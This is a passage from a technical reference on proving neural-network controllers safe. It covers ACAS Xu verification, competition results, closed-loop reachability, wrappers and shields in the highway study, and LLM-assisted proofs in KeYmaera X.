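The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks were later used to test repair methods. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers. A network takes the other aircraft's distance, two angles and two speeds, and calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

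Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter where the other aircraft is straight ahead. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and timed out on four. It also timed out when checking that one particular network never advises a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart vertically.

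One counterexample that Reluplex found was a real error. When a network had just advised "weak left" and the vertical separation was large, it should have either repeated that advice or declared the aircraft clear of conflict, but for one input it did neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

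Another property failed on 35 networks, but on reflection their behaviour was acceptable and the property was flawed. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, without accounting for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

The time a proof takes depends as much on the size of the input region as on the size of the network. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the network's advice. For one input, proving that the advice would stay the same took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

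### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verifiers are much better now. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each within a limit of 116 seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Dozens of the proofs took less than three seconds.

The main part of the competition had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on some of the test sets. The time limits for VGG16, the taxiing aircraft and the indoor objects are averages.

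| Network | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing aircraft, with generated images | 203,000 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects seen from a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
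| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Whole main track | | | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner answered every question about VGG16, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, although some of those questions involve changing only a single pixel. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, and their question set excludes those that a basic method could answer easily. The overall figure of 94% therefore reflects the choice of questions and does not measure the chance of success on a new network.

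The regions can also be tiny. In the moving-camera set, the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. For traffic signs, which matter more for driving, no program proved any of the 45 cases, and the winner found counterexamples in 36 of them.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this may reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to withstand small changes in every pixel. One, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. The same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be proven to stay correct under changes of up to that size.

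### From the network to the moving machine

All these results concern a single decision of the network. A proof that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" with an aircraft straight ahead rules out one bad piece of advice. The aircraft could still collide if the turn comes too late or the pilot reacts slowly. Researchers use the word "verified" for three different claims:

- **A property of the network:** every input in a region gives an acceptable output.
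- **Closed-loop safety for a limited time:** from every starting state in a region, the machine stays safe for, say, five seconds with the network in control.
- **Closed-loop safety without a time limit:** from every such state, the machine stays safe for as long as it runs.

None of the ten ACAS Xu properties is a closed-loop claim, and Katz and colleagues left later work to check whether following the advice prevents collisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the closed loop by working backwards and found that following these early networks' advice does not always prevent collisions. In one of its runs, the networks advise a weak right turn step after step before switching to a strong one.

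Most closed-loop proofs use reachability analysis, which follows sets of possible states from one command to the next, as in the proofs about decision trees. A network's command can vary within a box of states, whereas a tree's is fixed. The verifier therefore has to overestimate both the range of possible commands and the resulting motion, and each round starts from the previous round's overestimate.

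*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four programs of this kind on 12 test systems. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than the networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. The set of solved problems was almost the same as in 2025.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
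| Car following another | 6 | 5 s | All four programs proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two programs proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot driving round an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Two programs proved it for an ordinary controller |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One program proved it, for a smaller starting region |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

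The proof succeeds in the car example, but it covers a narrow case. The car in front starts at least 79 metres ahead and brakes at about 2 m/s². It is still travelling at about 23 m/s when the five seconds end, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of the stop. The braking-distance rule holds for the whole trip and allows for the car in front braking at up to 8 m/s² at any moment.

The overestimates grow so quickly for the quadrotor that one of the successful programs had to divide the starting region into 1,024 pieces. A third program, JuliaReach, could prove the requirement only for a region a hundredth as wide in each direction. For the cart and pole, the successful program shrank the region to 40% of its width in all four variables, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

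In the docking problem, the spacecraft must slow down as it approaches its target. Simulated flights look fine, but the computed set of states grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the comparison. The starting region also leaves little room, because at its nearest corner the spacecraft may begin at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s.

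A check can also fail because of the starting region. One test system, a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft about 130 feet above another is descending towards it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, the requirement holds for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but fails for 25.5 and 28.5.

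No network could have passed at the two faster descent rates. Even if the pilot applies the strongest acceleration the rules allow, a third of gravity, from the first second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second is less than 100 feet away after two seconds. That starting state is outside the safe set, like the car two feet from the wall. At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on which accelerations the pilot chooses, and the requirement fails if the pilot always picks the worst one permitted.

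Small modelling choices can also change the result. Three programs proved that a controller for a single pendulum works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that acts continuously, and the same controller fails under that assumption.

As with image classifiers, training can make the proof easier. The developers trained two controllers of the same size for the robot driving round an obstacle, one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. The program CORA took 412 seconds to check the first and 2.3 seconds to check the second.

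### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability analysis works forward step by step, so its proofs normally cover only a fixed period. For a proof without a time limit, engineers can use the same argument as for the safe set. If every step from a state in the set ends in the set, a machine that starts in the set never leaves it. The verifier then has to check only one step, but from every state in the set.

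To find the set before verifying it, many researchers now train a second network, called a certificate, to serve as the Lyapunov or barrier function. The certificate assigns a number to each state, and the verifier checks that these numbers meet that function's conditions.

The balancing machine from the discussion of Simplex makes a small example. Its tilt x obeys dx/dt = x + u, and for tilts up to 0.5 its controller uses u = −2x. With ten commands per second, a simple approximation of the next tilt is

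x + 0.1(x + u) = 0.9x

The two-unit network from the start of this section computes |x|, so it can serve as the certificate V. The verifier searches for a tilt with V(x) ≤ 0.5 from which V increases at the next step. It finds none, because V falls to 0.9 times its previous value at every step. A machine that starts within a tilt of 0.5 therefore never exceeds that tilt, at least in this approximation.

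For real problems, engineers join the controller, the plant model and the certificate into one network so that an ordinary verifier can analyse them together. The 2026 verification competition included 12 such certificates, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate had to mark only states that satisfy the safety limits, and the machine had to stay within the marked states. Three programs settled all 12 cases, showing that six certificates were correct and six were not.

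Another set of claims concerned a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and also has six state variables. Each claim covered the states between two values of the function. Only two programs could prove any of the claims, and the programs proved 68 and refuted 12. Six variables is therefore about the limit for such proofs in this competition, which is half as many as in the five-second quadrotor proof. A certificate has to hold throughout the machine's operating range, while a reachability proof can start from a small region.

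Another weakness of the quadrotor proofs is that their plant model is itself a small neural network, trained to approximate the equations of motion, because verifiers handle ReLUs more easily than sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply only to the approximation. Extending them to the original equations requires a bound on the approximation error, and extending them to a real quadrotor requires a further bound on how far it departs from those equations. VerSAILLE, with its verifier NCubeV, avoids learned certificates and derives the condition the network must meet from a proof about the plant.

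### Why camera-based driving is harder

Nobody can currently prove that a car steered from camera images won't hit pedestrians. The first obstacle is stating the requirement. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements describe objects and their positions, whereas a camera network receives pixels. To verify that the network recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that picks out the images with a pedestrian in them, and such a formula would make the network largely unnecessary.

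Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one labelled photograph, for example of a pedestrian, and prove that the network's answer stays the same when any of the pixels change slightly. This is useful against small disturbances, but the proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian half a metre to the left, because that shift changes some pixels by more than the proof allows. If the network overlooks the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof only confirms that it also overlooks the pedestrian in the slightly altered copies.

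One approach is to describe the images by what they show. In the competition's taxiing example, a generative network generates the view from the aircraft's camera, and the steering network receives that image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The requirement can therefore refer to the aircraft's position. In 59 of 60 cases, the winner proved that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula that engineers can use in a closed-loop analysis.

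In a similar test, a generative network produces a picture of a vehicle at a given distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The winner proved that the estimate is accurate enough in 8 cases, disproved it in 12 and left one undecided. This approach makes the question precise, but the proof covers only pictures that the generative network can produce. If that network's training images contained no snow, the proof probably won't apply on a snowy road.

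The second obstacle is size. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, but the winner still left 77 of 200 questions unresolved. Networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions can have billions of parameters. Zheng and colleagues don't expect anyone to verify such a model whole, and they argue that nobody needs to. They propose that engineers verify smaller components and connect them through contracts.

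In one cited case, researchers verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car. A proof about the braking could assume a contract for the perception network, for example that its distance estimates are right to within a metre in daylight, and allow for errors of that size. This assumption makes the proof manageable, but engineers have to determine by other means whether the perception network meets the contract.

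### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add up a network's terms in a different order, so the network in the car may compute slightly different outputs from the one in the proof. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding in Reluplex itself meant its results were not fully guaranteed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can use such errors to make a verifier return wrong results.

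Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the computer they run on, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were designed to fool verifiers, so the result is most worrying for a company that buys its network from someone it doesn't trust. A network not designed this way is likely to go wrong only when its output is very close to the limit. A proof with some margin would cover those cases, provided someone has worked out how large the rounding errors can get. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed network take considerably more computation.

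PyRAT, which came third in the competition, addresses this problem by accounting for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also avoid floating-point arithmetic by using quantised networks. The controllers that ReachECO repairs have a similar advantage because they convert exactly into digital circuits.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, entrants lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one. Even so, the judges counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions beforehand, so the judges can detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample.

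On the transformer questions, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, although the winner managed only 123. ACT may have found a better method, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The test set can't settle which, because most of the cases with known counterexamples had been removed from it. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to output each proof in a form that separate software can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checking software, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

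## One trusted model used three ways: wrapping and verification compared

Researchers usually test wrappers and verification on different machines, which makes the results hard to compare. The highway study by Prebet and colleagues is an exception. They proved one model of two cars safe, turned the proof into a formula, and applied the formula to the same neural network in three ways: as a monitor with a fallback, as a shield, and as the requirement for verifying the network.

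### From a proof to a formula

The model is written in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about machines that move continuously while their software makes decisions step by step. Prebet and colleagues introduce the logic with a deliberately unrealistic car on a line. The car's position is p, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. p must stay above 0, as if there were a wall at 0.

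Two short programs describe this car:

ctrl: v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0)

plant: t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

The first picks any velocity at all (v := ∗) and continues only if the test after the question mark succeeds. The second lets the position change at rate v for any length of time up to T. The safety claim is

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)∗] p > 0

The star means that the two programs repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Because the motion may stop at any moment up to T, the claim also covers the time between checks.

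To prove it, we show that a single round keeps p positive. If v is zero or positive, p doesn't fall. If v is negative, p is lowest at the end of the round, when it equals p + Tv, which the test has ensured is positive. The same reasoning applies to each later round, so the proof holds for any number of rounds.

KeYmaera X checks such proofs. A person usually supplies the main ideas, and each step must pass through a core of about 2,000 lines of code. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* reports that researchers have formally verified that core. For the highway study, KeYmaera X checked all eight proofs in about three minutes.

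The program ctrl describes every permitted controller, but a car needs a test for one particular command. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, derives that test. For the car on a line, it produces

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

where the plus signs mark values after the controller has acted. The controller may not change the position by itself, must choose a safe velocity, and must reset the clock. ModelPlex also proves that any command that passes this test is one that ctrl could have chosen, so the safety proof covers it. An engineer who translated the proof into a test by hand could make a mistake at this step.

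### Three uses of the same formula

Suppose the car is at p = 4 metres and T is half a second, so any velocity above −8 m/s is safe. A network gives a probability of 60% to −10 m/s, 30% to −5 m/s and 10% to standing still.

VeriPhy uses the formula as a monitor. The monitor rejects the network's first choice, −10 m/s, and switches to a fallback, which here would stop the car. VeriPhy also generates the monitor's code and a proof that the code, including its computer arithmetic, matches the model.

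Justified Speculative Control uses the formula as a shield. It removes −10 m/s from the list and takes the most probable action that remains, −5 m/s, so the car keeps moving. Engineers can apply the shield both during and after training.

VerSAILLE uses the formula before deployment. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved that if a network's command passes the ModelPlex test in every state of the safe set, then the machine is safe for unlimited time with the network in control. For the car on a line, the verifier has to show

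p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0

If a network computes v = −p − 0.1, for example, then p + Tv is 0.5p − 0.05, which is positive only when p is above 0.1. The verifier would report the positions from 0 to 0.1 metres as a counterexample region. A monitor would let this network drive until it came within 10 centimetres of the wall.

The proof in KeYmaera X already covers the machine's motion, so in VerSAILLE the verifier only has to examine one decision at a time. Reachability analysis has to follow the motion step by step.

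### The highway experiment

The full model has two cars in one lane. For a car behind another, the formula is the braking-distance rule plus an allowance for what the controller does before the next check. If the follower travels at v, accelerates at a, and can later count on braking at b, the allowance is

(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

The second bracket is the distance the car covers before the next check, and a/b accounts for the longer braking distance from the higher speed. Together, they give the 15 metres of reaction distance in the earlier two-car example if the follower holds its speed, or 21.35 metres if it accelerates at 2 m/s². A separate proof covers a car being approached from behind, where the fallback is to accelerate.

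Prebet and colleagues used highway-env, a driving simulator, to train a network with two layers of 256 neurons. The network can make the car brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Braking always passes the test while the car is in the safe set, so the formula restricts only the other two actions.

They ran 1,000 simulations per set-up in two kinds of traffic, always starting in the safe set. In the harder kind, the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car had only the weakest braking the specification allows. The table combines results from the paper and from Prebet and colleagues' slides. The reward is the simulator's score for good driving.

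| Traffic | | Network alone | Monitor with fallback | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Car in front brakes hard | Runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The 99.6% figure is a poor guide to how often the network would crash on a road, because the researchers chose conditions it had hardly encountered in training. But the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a wrapper and in none with either wrapper, which shows how little a wrapper depends on the network.

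The proof predicts those zeros, since every run began in the safe set. The runs mainly test whether the software and the simulator match the model closely enough for the proof to apply. They don't test VeriPhy's verified code, because the researchers used a simpler Python version.

In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not measurably reduce it. The monitor brakes whenever a command is unsafe, even if holding the speed would have been safe. The shield held the speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the car with the monitor never did. When the car in front braked hard, the two wrappers scored the same, presumably because braking was usually the only safe action.

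### What verification found

Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but a braking distance contains the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built NCubeV, which works in three stages:

1. It encloses each curved condition between straight lines.
2. It divides the possible inputs into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle.
3. It checks each apparent counterexample against the original curved condition and discards false alarms.

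In an aircraft example, NCubeV's way of dividing the inputs required about 19,000 separate queries to the verifier, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

For the first highway network, NCubeV took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions. Prebet and colleagues found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic by starting from situations in these regions, whereas 1,000 random starts had produced none. Braking would have prevented all 538. When the car in front braked hard, they found 3,593 crashes.

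They then tried to train a better network by starting 80% of the training runs in the safe set and giving the other cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They also cut each layer to 16 neurons to make verification easier, and assumed that every car brakes equally hard. The resulting small network, described at the start of this reference, had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car but still had 11,059 counterexample regions.

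The regions differ in size, and the second search covered up to five cars instead of two, so the two counts don't show that the second network was a quarter safer. In both cases, verification gave the researchers a detailed list of faults but no guarantee. Behind a braking car, the first network with a wrapper earned slightly more than the retrained network without one (16.47 against 16.08), although the first network's brakes were weaker in the test.

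Verification has succeeded elsewhere. Teuber and colleagues examined eight networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each network handles one type of previous advice. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, they proved two networks safe, leaving aside the advice "clear of conflict". The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one such region, the system reversed its earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

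In another of their tests, a network that steered a simulated airship did very well on average in random winds, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Where the model and the simulator disagree

Prebet and colleagues blame many of the highway networks' failures on the simulator, where the first network trained under different conditions from those in the proof. The simulated traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which was designed to study congestion and rarely makes cars brake hard. The network's car always had full braking power in training, although the specification allows for less. The simulator also seemed to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted situations.

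Some of the crashes were not real even within the model. When the researchers replayed the retrained network's crashes with full braking from the start, the car still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and in 40 behind a braking car. According to the proof, braking should have prevented all of these crashes.

The simulator's time steps caused these crashes. The simulator uses the Euler method, which treats speed as constant during each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s should stop after 90 metres. With ten steps per second, the calculation gives 91.5 metres, and with a hundred, 90.15. If the car in front is slower, its error is smaller, so the simulated gap shrinks by more than it should. With finer steps, the false crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes the network had caused remained.

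A wrapper wouldn't have helped in those 221 cases, because its fallback is also to brake. The numerical error is small, but a minimal safe gap leaves no room for it. For the guarantee to hold in such a simulator, an engineer must use finer steps or add a margin for the error.

ModelPlex can also produce a model monitor, which checks whether the machine moves as the model permits. If the car on a line starts at 10 metres with a velocity of −10 m/s, it should be at 5 metres after half a second. If it is at 4.5 metres, the model is wrong and its guarantee no longer applies.

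Justified Speculative Control normally restricts the network only while the model monitor indicates that the model is accurate. In highway-env, this would have switched the shield off most of the time, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the car was in the safe set. They also had to relax the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The shield's good results therefore come from a version that stayed on when the model was slightly wrong. This is useful in practice but goes beyond what the proof covers.

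In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer propose preparing several models in advance, each with its own proof. The controller may take only actions that are safe under all of them. When the observed motion contradicts a model, the software drops it, which gives the controller more actions to choose from. The machine stays safe if at least one of the original models is accurate, so engineers no longer have to know beforehand which one it is.

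### The three routes side by side

The table adds the repaired and simplified controllers from earlier in this reference to the comparison.

| | Wrapping | Replacing | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| When engineers obtain the guarantee | They prove the rule before deployment, and the wrapper enforces it on every command | Before deployment | Before deployment |
| What they must know | The plant and its current state, but nothing about the network | The plant and the whole of the new controller | The plant, a safe set and every weight in the network |
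| Extra work while the machine runs | A few comparisons for a formula, but seconds for a language model | None | None |
| Lost performance | 5% for the highway monitor and none for the shield, but more if the safe region is too small | Varies: repaired cruise controllers scored higher, pole-balancing trees lower | None from the proof, though training a network to pass may cost some |
| Need for a fallback | Yes, or at least one safe action in every state | No | No |
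| After retraining | The guarantee still holds | Engineers must repeat the check | Engineers must repeat the proof |

The methods in all three columns require a model of the plant. If the real car brakes worse than the model assumes, a verified network is no safer than a wrapped one. Verification is most attractive where no fallback exists, as Prebet and colleagues point out, or where a machine must operate without a monitor.

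The routes also combine well. From a list of counterexample regions, engineers can see where a network needs more training and how often a monitor would have to intervene. They can then deploy the improved network with the monitor still on.

### The case against wrappers

According to SRI International's patent, wrappers have high run-time overhead, may add delay or hysteresis, and may require larger safety margins than necessary. The patent also describes bad cases in which there may be no useful bounds on a complex controller.

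A wrapper that uses a formula like the one in the highway study needs little computation. Kopylov and colleagues built a wrapper of this type for an off-road vehicle and call its computing load negligible, because it only evaluates some inequalities. The objection that wrappers need too much computation is fair for those that plan an escape route in every cycle, and more so for those that consult a language model.

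At 30 m/s, each extra millisecond before the car reacts adds 3 centimetres to the gap it needs, so a monitor that takes 10 milliseconds adds 30 centimetres to a gap of nearly 50 metres. Simplex designs that use two thresholds to stop rapid switching deliberately introduce hysteresis, which means that the system's response depends on what happened before. The highway monitor checks each command separately and needs no such memory.

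The criticism that safety margins are too cautious has more truth in it. In an early version of the off-road project, the proved safe region excluded too many of the target points set by the vehicle's planner. Kopylov and colleagues relaxed the definition of the region and redid the proof. They suspect that even the new region is too small, because their trained networks tended to learn a less cautious one.

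A controller that has been replaced or verified still needs the safety margin. VerSAILLE requires a network to satisfy the same formula that a monitor would enforce, so a verified car must keep the same distance from the car in front as a monitored one. A repaired controller can follow more closely only if engineers assume less dangerous behaviour, for example that the car in front never brakes.

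The last criticism does not apply to wrapping, since a wrapper needs no bounds on the controller. It does need a good model of the machine, and the off-road project had serious trouble on this point. The vehicle, a Polaris MRZR that the US Army had fitted for autonomous driving, had to reach a series of points with the right heading and speed. The proof took several person-months and was, as far as the researchers knew, the largest safety proof done in KeYmaera X.

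The proof assumed that the vehicle could change its steering instantly. The wrapper worked in a simulator with a similar assumption, where an early network reached over 99% of the feasible points. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately, so the researchers retrained the network in a more realistic simulator. The army's testers then found that the retrained network followed the path more closely than the old controller. But the wrapper did not apply to the real vehicle, because nobody had a proof for a model that realistic.

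### The case against verification

Supporters of wrappers object that verification doesn't scale. In the worst case, the time NCubeV needs grows in proportion to

2^(M + N + 2^I)

where N is the number of ReLU units, I the number of inputs and M the number of separate conditions in the formula. Each extra unit can double the time. An extra input squares the factor 2^(2^I), which is 65,536 for four inputs and over 4 billion for five.

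Actual runs were much faster. The aircraft networks had 270 ReLU units each, and NCubeV took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours on each one. The first highway network had 512 units, 16 times as many as the retrained one, but took less than twice as long, probably because its search covered fewer cars. A few hours of computing before deployment is reasonable for a safety-critical machine, even if engineers must repeat it after each retraining.

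The objection is therefore weak for these small networks. Some real applications, such as aircraft systems that use a network to compress a table of advice, need nothing larger. The objection remains strong for networks that drive from camera images, because a proof of this type has to cover every state in the safe set, but verifiers can handle large networks only in tiny regions around single inputs.

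The more immediate problem is that most networks fail verification. Of the eight aircraft networks and two highway networks, only two passed. Teuber and colleagues say the current bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time. Faster verifiers would find faults sooner, but engineers would still have to train a network without any. A wrapper can be useful even when the network has thousands of faults.

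### Proofs written by AI

Both VerSAILLE and the wrappers begin with a proof about the plant, and until recently an expert had to write it. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave this job to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*. They chose five problems that KeYmaera X couldn't solve automatically, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant.

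The language model first analyses the problem and then proposes a proof. If KeYmaera X rejects it, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. GPT-5 proved all five problems, for between about 6 and 16 dollars each. When it received a full list of its failed attempts instead of the summaries, it proved only two. An expert had needed three days for the cooling system. Two sets of AI runs both succeeded on it, and together they took under an hour and a half and cost less than 13 dollars.

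Nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning, because KeYmaera X checks every step and rejects false proofs. The language model can also write the rule that the controller must obey. The same team's software found a correct rule for four of the five problems when given a description of the kind of solution wanted and a budget of 10 dollars per problem.

AI can help with barrier certificates in the same way. The usual method searches for a certificate and the evidence for it at the same time, so it has to solve equations in which the unknowns multiply each other. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a language model to propose the certificate, which ordinary software can then check by solving a much easier, convex problem. They report that this is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical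 methods. *LLM2Cert* (2026) also combines certificates written by a language model with machine checking, including in the proof assistant Lean.

*BarrierBench* (2025) notes that the general safety question is undecidable even for some machines with very simple motion, which means that no program can always answer it. But engineers need proofs only for the machines they build. Those proofs used to take experts days or months, and are now closer to needing only some computing time. None of these studies attempted a proof as large as the one for the off-road vehicle, so the time saved there is still a guess.

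Making proofs easier to produce helps wrappers more than verification. Engineers could relax a cautious safe region several times, proving it again each time, or maintain proofs for several models of the same car. For verification, AI makes the requirement easier to derive, but the search through the network takes as long as before.

The model itself is harder to check, because KeYmaera X will accept a correct proof even if the model describes the car wrongly. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could translate 20 physics problems into differential game logic, an extension of the logic in the highway study. OpenAI's o3, an older model than GPT-5, succeeded on 70% with five attempts at each. Its remaining answers may also have been right, but they were too complicated for the checking software. Two weaker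 models managed 45% and 20%, so newer ones will probably do better.

One flawed model in that study concerned an object's average speed over a three-stage trip. It allowed every stage to last zero seconds, in which case any average speed counted as correct. The checking software caught the mistake because the textbook gave the right answer. No textbook gives the answer for a new vehicle, so engineers have to compare the model's predictions with measurements from test drives. For the off-road vehicle, a language model might now write the proof for a model with slow steering, but someone would still have to measure how slowly the vehicle steers.

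## Where the assumptions fail: sensing, physics and the fallback

A correct proof protects people only if the machine on the road behaves as the proof assumes. For a learned controller with a wrapper, this takes four premises:

1. The state that the sensors report is close enough to the true state.
2. The plant stays within the limits stated in the model.
3. The wrapper is switched on and acts in time.
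4. The fallback leaves the machine somewhere safe.

A verified or repaired controller without a wrapper still depends on the first two assumptions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) warns that such assumptions may lie deep inside a model, where users and even the modellers can overlook them. It recommends proving only how the software decides, whatever information it receives. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but a car that brakes for every pedestrian its sensors report can still hit one they miss.

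### Errors in the sensed state

If a measurement error has a known limit, engineers can allow for it. In the example of two cars at 30 m/s, suppose the sensors may overstate the gap by up to 2 metres and the leader's speed by up to 1 m/s. A leader actually travelling at 29 m/s stops in 3.7 metres less, and adding the 2-metre gap error raises the required gap from 48.75 to about 54.4 metres. Engineers can also work backwards from the proof to find the accuracy that a perception contract must specify, as *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes.

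No such allowance covers an obstacle the software misses altogether. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the software failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, it detected a pedestrian but kept reclassifying her.

A monitor therefore needs its own model of the surroundings. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes a dilemma in how to build it. If conventional software builds the model, it will probably be cruder than the main system's learned one and cause false alarms. (If it were as good, the main system could use it too.) If a neural network builds it, engineers still have the problem that the monitor was meant to solve.

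Perception Simplex uses conventional software for a simpler task. To brake in time, a car has to know that something is in the way and how far away it is, but not what it is. The monitor uses lidar, a stack of spinning lasers that measure distance. It calculates the slope of the line between neighbouring points in each vertical column. On a flat road the slope is zero, and the monitor treats a change of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle.

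If two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope climbs from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps. At least one of these steps must be 45 degrees or more, so the software is certain to notice the obstacle. For any lidar, engineers can then calculate how tall an object must be, at each distance, for detection to be certain. From that distance they get a speed limit:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here D is the distance available for stopping, a is the braking rate and L is the delay before braking. The simulated car's lidar had a range of 100 metres, but it was certain to detect something as low as the back of a saloon car (0.75 metres) only within about 21 metres. With brakes that deliver 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h.

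Bansal and colleagues tried the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 of these apparent misses to inaccurate labels in the data and 10 to the software splitting one vehicle into two, and concluded that the detector had missed none. They also simulated a stationary car ahead and hid it from the neural network. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as when the moving car braked from the start.

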